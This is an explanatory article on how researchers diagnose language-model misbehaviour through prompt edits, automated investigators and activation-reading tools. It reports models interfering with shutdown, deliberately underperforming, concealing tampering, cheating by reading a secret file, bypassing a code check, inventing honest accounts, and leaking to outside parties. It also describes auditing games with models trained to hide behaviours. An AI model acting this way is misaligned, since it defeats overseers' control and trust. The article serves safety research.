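| The prompt no longer mentions the unsupervised workflow | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt warns that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| The prompt warns that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
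| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |

The first edit was meant to remove the ethical problem, and it had about twice the effect of any other in the table. The two warnings about the company are well-designed tests because the hypothesis makes a specific prediction about them. If Kimi were warning investors for the company's sake, it should stop when told that a warning would ruin the company, but it kept warning them almost as often.

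Another experiment changed only the recipient of the email. The whistleblowing rate was 88% when the recipient was the company's board, 65% for investors, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues argue that a model motivated only by ethics would have disclosed the surveillance at more similar rates across recipients. They conclude that Kimi was mainly protecting recipients with money at stake, and that ethical concern was still the largest single factor.

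The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Switching from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. But a letter to a landlord also has less reason to discuss a company's clients, so the landlord edit may change more than the recipient's financial stake. The surveillance and the recipient both matter a great deal, but each may not account for a fixed share of the behaviour. The separate drops for ethics, workflow, investors, law and country add up to 70 points, more than the 65 there were to remove.

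### Causes that hide behind other causes

Moving the company to Sweden made a difference of only 6 points, which the researchers did not find significant. An investigator who tested only that edit would have ruled out the country as a factor. Singh and colleagues then combined edits. With the ethical and legal triggers removed, the country did matter, but only when the legal review said that the company's investor materials described the contract as "regional security services" without naming the client. That sentence gave Kimi a separate reason to warn investors, since it suggested that somebody was misleading them.

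| With the ethical and legal triggers removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about misleading materials kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

Compared with the top-left figure, changing only the country lowers the rate by 5 points, and removing only the sentence raises it by 1. If the effects added up, making both changes would give 14%, but the actual figure is 3%. Either cue alone was enough to keep some of the whistleblowing going, so it continued when only one was removed.

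The opposite happened with Claude Code, where an instruction did harm only in combination with others. When two causes are both necessary for a failure, removing either one stops it, so an investigator who removes them one at a time will blame both. If either cause is sufficient by itself, the failure continues after each removal, and the investigator will blame neither.

One remedy is to start with the stripped-down scenario and add details back. In that scenario, at the bottom right, whistleblowing is rare. Adding back the sentence raises it to 13%, and adding back Myanmar raises it to 19%, so this approach reveals both causes. But adding details back one at a time would miss causes that only work together, so it makes sense to test by removing details as well. Singh and colleagues recommend testing factors both alone and in combination.

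### Seeking agreement between methods

Nobody knows the true reason for Kimi's behaviour, so the researchers couldn't check their explanation against it. *Model Incrimination*, the follow-up paper, extended the post's work to six test environments. Its standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments, because two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

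For the email case, the additional methods mostly consisted of asking Kimi about its motives. When it had to justify each edit to the email, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every run, and ethical concerns in 84% of runs. When it had to rank its motives after a run, it most often ranked human rights first. When the researchers asked why it had warned investors in particular, with protecting them and holding the company accountable as possible answers, it chose protection in all 70 cases.

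Singh and colleagues see the ranking and the 70 answers as support for their conclusions, but they also say the justifications overstate legal and financial duties. Investigators can't easily tell which self-reports to believe unless they already know the cause. The methods also share a weakness, since the same model produced all the answers and may give whichever reason sounds best.

Another of their cases used more varied evidence. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had made the questions easy to stop people from using the model in weapons. When the researchers then asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs. They first checked that R1 understood the question, and then rewrote the note to say that the copy had changed the questions for fun. R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs.

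In one run, R1 reasoned that it was the same model as the note's author and so had to act consistently with what that copy had done. If this was why R1 concealed the tampering, it should report tampering by someone else more often. When the researchers attributed the note to a whistleblowing developer, concealment fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. Greater trust in its own copy doesn't seem to explain this, because R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). The researchers also regenerated the reasoning while rejecting sentences about the note's author, and concealment fell to 33.0%. This case is stronger than the one about the email because not all of these tests depend on R1's explanation of itself, but they don't show which idea about the earlier copy had the effect.

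A motive can also predict gradual changes in a behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix existing errors in some code before a check would let it save its work. In 13% of runs, it got around the check instead, against its instructions. If it did this to avoid the effort, it should do so less often when there are fewer errors, and it did. A rival explanation would have to predict the same gradual change, which is harder than explaining why a behaviour disappears after a single edit.

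The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that its developers would disapprove of the shortcut. If it did, it might try to hide the shortcut, for example by choosing a narrow review that would miss it. Kimi never favoured the narrow review after taking shortcuts. But this is only weak evidence that it didn't know, because it might not have realised that the narrow review would hide the shortcut, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

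### The o3 case: two explanations for the same data

Singh and colleagues also studied a test in which a model had to answer ten arithmetic questions, and a documentation file said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%.

The models may have underperformed to avoid the consequences, which would be worrying, or because they thought the user wanted a low score, which would be harmless. R1's reasoning showed a lot of confusion about what the user wanted, so the researchers edited the scenario to make the file look less like an instruction, without telling the model to do its best. One version removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the threat as a comment for developers and lengthened the file. Another moved the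 threat to a record of deleted text, with a note that the policy still applied but that the model should not have seen it. With these changes, underperformance fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. The researchers concluded that confusion "fully explained" the behaviour of both models.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* disagreed in the comments on *Why did my model do that?*. That earlier study had found that o3 underperformed at least partly to avoid consequences for its deployment or abilities. The two sides then worked out which results could distinguish between their explanations.

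| Change | If o3 misreads the user's wishes | If o3 avoids the consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a good score more and more explicitly | Underperformance falls gradually | It falls gradually, as the request comes to outweigh the threat | It fell gradually |
| Threaten something unrelated to the model's deployment or abilities | It falls, because the threat no longer clashes with a prompt about deployment | It falls | It fell |
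| Make the file look less like an instruction, but keep the threat | It falls | It changes little | It fell from 31.6% to 0% |
| Remove deployment from the prompt, but keep the threat | It falls | It changes little | It persisted in many versions |

The first two results fit both explanations, so collecting more of them would not have helped decide between the two. One of the post's authors asked for the last test, and the critic supplied results from 200 runs per condition. Several versions of the prompt that didn't mention deployment still produced significant underperformance when the threat concerned deployment or lost knowledge, but none did when the threat was unrelated. The author agreed that this answered the objection and regretted the words "fully explained".

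Confusion about the user's wishes still seems a good explanation for most of R1's behaviour. For o3, the last two rows give conflicting evidence. Both causes may contribute, or the result may depend on details such as the documentation files, which differed between the two studies. The critic claimed only that avoiding consequences explains some of o3's underperformance, not necessarily most of it.

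The critic worried more broadly that some combination of edits can probably make almost any bad behaviour disappear, and that an investigator can then blame whatever the edits were supposed to remove. Singh and colleagues could partly answer this, because they had developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, rather than searching for a combination that would stop o3's bad behaviour. But they had not investigated o3 closely, and anyone relying on the original post would have dismissed a motive for which there was real evidence.

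### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A longer dispute about self-preservation began in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems and was notified partway through that its computer would shut down. In 79 of 100 initial runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown and could carry on working.

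Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time. Critics pointed out that Palisade had also told the models to finish the problems, which they couldn't do after a shutdown. Palisade responded by adding "even if you have not completed the task" to clarify the instruction, but OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs. The behaviour persisted even when Palisade used its strongest wording, that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

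In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a rival explanation. The researchers, two of whom later worked on the forensics study, built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it reasoned that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The researchers suspected that the model didn't know which instruction took priority, so they varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

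| What Gemini's instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

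o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. These percentages aren't comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a brief look around before complying. Palisade counted only successful interference.

The jump from 84% to 100% shows that clearer instructions can stop the behaviour in these models, but not that unclear instructions were the whole cause, because a model with a weak tendency to preserve itself might also obey a stronger instruction. The new wording also told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because some runs had counted as failures when it stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the improvement may come from that added instruction.

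The threat to wipe the model has the same weakness as the test of Kimi's country, though it seems like the most direct test of self-preservation. An instruction that already produces perfect compliance can hide a smaller influence. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, since the rate had room to fall.

The last row is better evidence against self-preservation as an end in itself. The shutdown no longer prevents the model from finishing its work, no instruction gives the shutdown special priority, and all three models still comply. A model that wanted to avoid shutdown even when its task was unaffected should have resisted at least sometimes. But none of these tests distinguishes a model that is confused about priorities from one that understands them and puts its task first.

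Much of the argument is about that distinction. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one critic argues that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what safety researchers have long feared, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after being switched off. On this view, clear instructions may just outweigh that reasoning for now. A Google DeepMind researcher replies that a model pursuing the task it was given is much less worrying than one with a lasting drive to survive, because people can still control the first with instructions. Another reply compares the scenario to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game may assume that getting around the rule is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning contained similar ideas in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply without a warning. With a warning, it failed less often,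 but 89% of those failures contained such ideas.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were largely trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. The remaining factual disagreement is whether clear instructions are enough to eliminate resistance. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. Palisade later found that Google DeepMind's wording also left some resistance in at least one model.

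*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gives Palisade's fuller results, from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Stronger and clearer instructions changed the rates, which fits Google DeepMind's explanation, but moving the instruction to the system prompt consistently made models less likely to obey it. If models were only unsure which instruction had priority, that move should have helped, because developers usually intend the system prompt to outrank the user's message. Palisade Research also reported in February 2026 that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate shutdown resistance in simulated trials of a robot controlled by a language model.

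Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour in the three models that Google DeepMind tested, but they don't explain well why a model would interfere in 97% of runs after being explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind says that its results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

### Edits that do more or less than intended

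Changing one sentence of a prompt can change more than one possible cause of the model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues had Kimi K2 Thinking guess a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 tries, with hints that were right only 70% of the time. The model could cheat by reading the file that contained the number, and it did so in 76.8% of runs. To test whether the pressure of a formal assessment caused the cheating, the researchers presented the task as a casual game. Cheating fell to 56.5%, but the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which is another reason to look for the file. Removing the pressure may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the 20 percentage points they measured.

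An edit can also do too little. In the arithmetic test, the obvious fix for R1's confusion was to tell it that the evaluation should give an accurate picture of its "maximum mathematical capabilities". R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the sentence but gave more weight to the threat in the documentation. Someone looking only at the rates might have concluded that the remaining underperformance was unrelated to confusion.

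The edit that replaced people with vehicles in the email case probably had both problems. Kimi stopped mentioning human rights in its justifications but still cited ethical concerns in 26% of them, so some of the whistleblowing that remained (35%) may have been ethically motivated. Tracking vehicles is also less likely than persecuting a minority to break the law or embarrass an investor, so the edit may have weakened other motives for whistleblowing.

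Singh and colleagues deal with this by reading the model's reasoning before and after an edit to see whether it understood the change as they intended. They also try several differently worded edits aimed at the same motive, which takes many more runs. If the edits have different side effects but move the rate in the same direction, that motive is more likely to be the cause.

### How many runs a comparison needs

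If a behaviour occurs with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> before an edit and *p*<sub>2</sub> after it, and each condition has *n* independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

√[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*]

An automated investigation by Anthropic measured the effect of each prompt edit over 30 responses. With 30 responses per condition, a drop from 65% to 35% has a standard error of about 12.3 points, so the difference is 2.4 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96. A drop from 65% to 55%, like those for the legal and investor edits, would be only 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise.

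To plan a test, an investigator also chooses its power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. For 80% power at the usual threshold, the number of runs per condition is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

| True rates before and after the edit | Runs needed per condition |
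|---|---|
| 65% and 35% | 40 |
| 65% and 55% | 370 |
| 65% and 59% | 1,020 |

A test with 30 runs per condition would miss even the largest of these effects about one time in three. The last row shows the rates for Kimi's country in the original scenario. There, a result of "no significant effect" is very weak evidence that the change had no effect, unless the researchers ran the model about a thousand times per condition.

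Interactions are even harder to detect because they are differences between differences. In the table of countries and cues, the move to Sweden lowered the rate by 16 points without the sentence and by 5 points with it, so the interaction is 11 points. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the 16-point drop would be convincing at 3.7 standard errors, but the interaction would be suggestive at best, at 1.7 standard errors. One could be confident that the country affects the rate when the sentence is absent, but less confident that the effect is larger than when the sentence is present.

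Testing many edits brings the opposite risk, that an edit will seem to work by chance. If ten edits do nothing and each has a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. An investigator who tries ten edits and reports the one that seemed to work should repeat that test with fresh runs.

### When models show less of their reasoning

Singh and colleagues got most of their hypotheses from reading the model's reasoning. Without it, it would have been hard to guess that R1 was trying to be consistent with an earlier copy of itself, and investigators have to think of an explanation before they can edit a prompt to test it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point with an imaginary tool that correctly answers any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour. Such a tool might be good enough to monitor the model, but an investigator would still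 need to know what to ask.

The same post warns that investigators will need other sources of hypotheses if future models reason less openly or without producing readable text. Singh and colleagues had already met a mild version of this problem with o3. They couldn't read its full reasoning, so they were less confident about its motives.

Visible reasoning can also mislead. The critic in the o3 discussion warned that models sometimes conclude in their reasoning that the user wanted whatever they were about to do. An investigator who reads such a transcript will consider confusion the most likely explanation, and may never consider a more serious one.

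Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is a poor substitute for changing its prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether reading the secret number from the file had been legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 runs. When they showed it the same kind of run as someone else's work, it never said yes. In another 20 runs, they told it that they had no record of what it had done and asked it to explain its solution. In 4 of those runs, it invented an account of an honest search.

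The later steps depend less on seeing the model's reasoning. The tests that separated the two explanations for o3 used only its scores, so an investigator could repeat them on a model that showed no reasoning. It would be harder to check whether an edit had changed the model's interpretation as intended, because the researchers spotted both the puzzle-solving in the number game and R1's disregard for the clarification by reading what the models wrote.

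Past cases could supply some of the missing hypotheses, much as Alaboudi and LaToza proposed for ordinary bugs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the planted text for an attack, which it had been trained to ignore. An investigator who knows that case can test for the same mistake in another model without seeing that model's reasoning. But a list of only innocent explanations would be a biased starting point, and it wouldn't have helped anyone find what the critic found in o3.

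## Automated investigators and tools that read a model's internals

The prompt experiments on Kimi and o3 took so much human work that the researchers could study only a handful of behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave most of this work to AI agents. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests explanations of it, for about two dollars per investigation. They then used the results to check whether tools that read a model's internal calculations help explain its behaviour.

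### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE works in four steps.

1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
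3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge, also a model, reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

One prompt to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, was a request to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and the range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

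When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the error rate fell to 1 response in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma made the error because it relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

This hypothesis is a good one because it could easily have turned out to be wrong. It also roughly locates the problem in the prompt's parameter names, though it is debatable whether the fault lies there. The names are misleading, so the script's author could change them, or Google could train Gemma to follow the arithmetic more carefully. The experiments don't show why Gemma relies on names so much. Karvonen and colleagues count a statement as an explanation if prompt edits can test it, and leave aside the model's internal workings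 and training.

Other causes are harder to guess. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user's prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

Many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers rely only on the measured effect of each edit. They call an edit effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. With 30 responses per condition, a 50-point change is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ineffective label is less reliable, because an edit with a real effect of 30 points would still receive it about one time in nine.

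CHIVE's data also favour simple causes. For the main tests, the researchers kept only behaviours with a concrete cause, edits that changed one thing, and results that an agent could reproduce. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it excludes cases like Kimi's whistleblowing, where either of two cues was enough to sustain the behaviour. The researchers also found fewer behaviours with a concrete cause in more capable models. The same 4,714 prompts produced 1,497 usable edits for the small Qwen3-8B and 1,076 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

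### Testing tools that read activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called **activations** for each token. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into something people can read, in the hope of seeing what a model represents but doesn't write down. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a piece of text is positive.
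- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in ordinary prose. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, one copy of the model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate.
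- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into a few active "features", each with a short label.

In the test, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to its prompt. It estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 points. One version of the agent had only the transcript, while each of the others could also use one of the tools up to five times. None could run the edited prompt, since that would have given them the answer. Like the model in VerifyMAS, the agent judged a hypothesis that somebody else had supplied.

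The researchers scored the agents by AUROC, the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen effective edit higher than a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the test with agents based on two other companies' models. These are the scores on 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
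|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers still found no benefit even after varying the number of tool calls and the amount of text the agent could examine, testing a second target model, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

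The agents did use what the tools told them. For `randomNum`, the natural-language autoencoder produced a description of a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent predict that renaming the parameters would matter. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent using it wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. The agent with only the transcript correctly traced the name to that setting.

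Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's output. The tools nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The agent needed evidence of whether the feature caused the behaviour, and an explicit statement that it did appeared for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by just 0.001.

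As with spectrum-based localisation, finding a concept in the activations near a behaviour is evidence only of correlation. The missing evidence also seems to have made the agent too sceptical. The main change with the natural-language autoencoder was that the agent predicted more often that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones.

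### Why the researchers still use the tools

Karvonen and colleagues don't recommend giving up these tools. Three of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which uses such tools to check its models before release. In their summary of the work, they point out that nobody needs an activation-reading tool to predict the effect of a prompt edit, because running the edit is easy. The tools are meant for questions that no experiment can settle cleanly, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. CHIVE's behaviours are also mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly.

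These are fair points, but they show only that the tools might work better elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that finding no benefit on simple, checkable behaviour isn't encouraging for the harder cases. They also observe that claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction about its behaviour. For example, the claim that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought it was allowed to is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the check alone. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" and saying which findings came from a tool and which were already visible in the transcript.

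Defenders of the tools also argue that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user not being a native English speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Investigators rarely trace a behaviour to a faulty part of the model's training, and the tool helped them do so in this case.

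Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an investigator would have needed the tool to think of this cause. They described the language switching and three other published cases to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts for each model on each case. Only four cases were available, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced the wording. But the test suggests that a capable model can often list the right cause from a description of a failure, and that choosing between the candidates is harder.

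### Games in which the tools did help

The tools' good reputation comes largely from **auditing games**, in which researchers train a model to hide a behaviour or keep a secret, then test whether an investigator can find it. Because the researchers know what the model is hiding, they can grade the investigation.

In one game, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that added chocolate to recipes and had dozens of other odd behaviors. Its training had included fabricated research papers about errors in the programs that score models' answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those errors. The investigator, another AI agent, had to discover that the odd behaviors were all attempts to do this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in fewer than 3% without it, even when it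 had other tools for reading activations. But when the investigator could search the collection of text that contained the fabricated papers, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested an activation oracle on models that hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

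*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, found more mixed results. It tested 56 models built with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

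The effect of the activation tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. When they had used documents describing the behaviour to instil it, and the weaker of two methods to teach concealment, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger method, the tools lowered it by three to four points. The three most effective tools had a second model write many varied prompts or opening words for the target to continue, and did not use activations. Runs with these tools succeeded 52% to 58% of the time.

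One planted behaviour was a bias against regulating AI. On one of the easier targets, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. A source of hypotheses should work this way, by providing clues that the agent then tests. But with a tool that supplied varied opening words and had no access to activations, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

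Another model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can supply relevant evidence without the agent reaching the right hypothesis.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking of methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Tools that use a target model's activations generally helped a small auditing model guess the target's secrets, but starting the target's answer for it, with words like "My secret is", was more effective. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three games.

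### What differs between the two kinds of test

Someone looking for a planted secret can search the activations for a concept unrelated to the text. If a model's activations represent gold while it discusses the weather, "gold" is probably its secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, like the name `max`, which we would expect the model to represent anyway. The cause therefore doesn't stand out, and the investigator has to determine which of many ordinary parts of the prompt changed the model's behavior.

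Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. The difference in activations over the first few tokens revealed that subject, even when the models processed unrelated text. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general aim as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

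Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. For an early draft, they trained two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model without unrelated conversations, which made the activation tools look "unrealistically effective" on the secret-word models. Researchers similarly misjudged fault localisers when they tested them on artificial faults.

The investigator in the games could also talk to the target and follow up whatever the tool suggested, whereas CHIVE's agents had to answer without testing anything. CHIVE therefore measures whether the tools help someone judge a hypothesis, while the games measure whether they help someone find and confirm one. The games are more realistic in allowing tests, since an investigator with a real failure can run them, but CHIVE's behaviours are more realistic. A fairer trial would give agents naturally occurring failures, let them experiment, and count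 how many experiments they needed with and without the tools.

### Looking for a behaviour's place inside the model

Some researchers try to find the part of a model that produces a behaviour, which would be the closest equivalent to finding the line of code that causes a bug. Early work concentrated on facts. For example, researchers can use a method called causal tracing to study why a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". They scramble the model's representation of the tower's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in one layer, or stage of calculation, at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, the fact seems to be stored there.

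Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether such layers were also the best places to change a fact by editing the model's weights. They found that the strength of the tracing result barely predicted where an edit would work, and that edits to other layers could work just as well. Similarly, the developers of the mail program could stop an overflow at line 6, although the fault was in line 3. In a model, though, nobody can read the code to see where the fault is.

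Newer studies don't repeat that test directly, because they mostly change activations during a run instead of editing stored weights. But they also find that a location in the model can influence a behaviour without controlling it. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, it ended the poem with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model at that point. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", which is evidence that the plan affects the ending. The researchers suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan has more influence at a different layer or is spread over several tokens.

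In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) draw hypotheses from a map of important places and then test them. They asked two small reasoning models whether the writer of a story about an ethical dispute was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user suggested that the writer was. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. Yet the researchers found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses openly mentioned the suggestion.

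To find where the suggestion acted, the researchers kept a written response fixed and compared the probability the model gave each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They trained a small add-on to adjust the activations halfway through the model so that one set of probabilities turned into the other, then calculated how much each adjustment contributed. The places that seemed to matter included many spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, as well as the wording of the question. Words like "analyze", where one might expect the reasoning to happen, were less prominent.

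The map describes the add-on, so the researchers tested the idea on the original model. They copied in activations from a run with the other prompt at the suggested places and measured how far the word probabilities moved towards those of that prompt. Replacing the activations at both the question and filler tokens closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. Replacing them at the same number of randomly chosen tokens closed much less of it.

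The map led to a hypothesis that passed its test, but more than four-fifths of the suggestion's influence remained unexplained. The researchers did not trace the behavior to a single place, as a programmer might trace a bug to one line of code. They also knew the cause from the start, because they had written the suggestion themselves. Their method is useful for understanding how a known cause acts inside the model, but someone investigating an unexplained failure would first have to find the cause.

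### Who should do the investigating

CHIVE's low cost is a strong argument for letting AI agents run prompt experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence about how well these agents choose experiments. It gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised processor.

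Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. But the aim was to raise a score, which doesn't require understanding why a change worked.

The models' weaknesses matter more in an investigation than in work to improve a score, because mistaking a lucky result for a real effect can produce a false diagnosis rather than just waste some time. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

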